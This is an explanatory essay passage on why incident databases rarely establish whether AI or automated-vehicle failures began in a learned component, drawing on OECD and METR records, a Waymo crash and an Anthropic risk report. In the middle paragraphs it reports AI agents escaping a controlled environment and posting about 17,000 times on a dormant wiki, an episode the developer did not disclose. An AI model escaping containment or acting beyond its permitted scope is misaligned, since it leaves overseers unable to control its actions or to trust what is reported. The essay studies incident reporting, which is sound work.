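The available records rarely establish causes reliably enough for researchers to count how many incidents began in a learned component. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on one week in July, and few incidents receive even that much outside attention.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news reports. One entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated. The entry records a malfunction or failure, inferred from an article's mention of agents escaping a controlled environment. It is dated 31 July, almost four weeks before OpenAI published its findings about training rewards, impossible tasks and reduced safeguards. Researchers who coded causes from entries like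 this would mostly be measuring what journalists knew at the time. Checking whether two coders agree, a standard test of reliability, wouldn't fix this, because both could read the same article and reach the same wrong answer.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more careful but has the same problem. METR used a language model to search public documents for agent incidents, then graded them. It found 21 in documents Anthropic published about its own models and 3 in an OpenAI blog post. These counts reflect how much each company publishes, so they can't show whose agents misbehave more. METR warns that many public accounts contain too little information to interpret easily, and that companies may have missed or not disclosed worse incidents.

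Companies do not disclose every incident. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers, and reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) notes that no American law required OpenAI to disclose it. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe.

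Road incidents have better records, but they also have gaps. American rules require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not the miles those vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. The recall form includes a field headed "Description of the cause". This field is blank in the recall reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, although the descriptions of the defects give some explanation.

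On 23 January 2026, according to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, struck a child who ran across a street near a primary school from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Different analysts might code the cause as the child's dash, the illegal parking or the car's failure to slow down enough near a school. To choose between these, an analyst would need to know how fast the car was going, when it first detected the child and what a careful human driver would have done. NHTSA's investigation may provide this information, but a database entry based on the first news reports can't.

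### Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of mid-July. Among other dangers, it assessed the risk that a model might pursue aims its developers did not intend and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in February, but accepted that the evidence could still plausibly support a "very low" rating.

The report concerns a possible catastrophe, so it can't show where actual incidents start, but it is relevant to whether developers have a method for finding dangerous faults before use. If the same evidence can support either of two ratings, choosing between them takes judgement, which suggests that Anthropic has no precise test for this kind of fault. Outsiders could not easily check that judgement, because the company used its most capable model at the time only internally. The report is less clear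 about what would reduce harm most. Better ways of examining a model would help, but so would better monitoring, which depends partly on how a company organizes its work.
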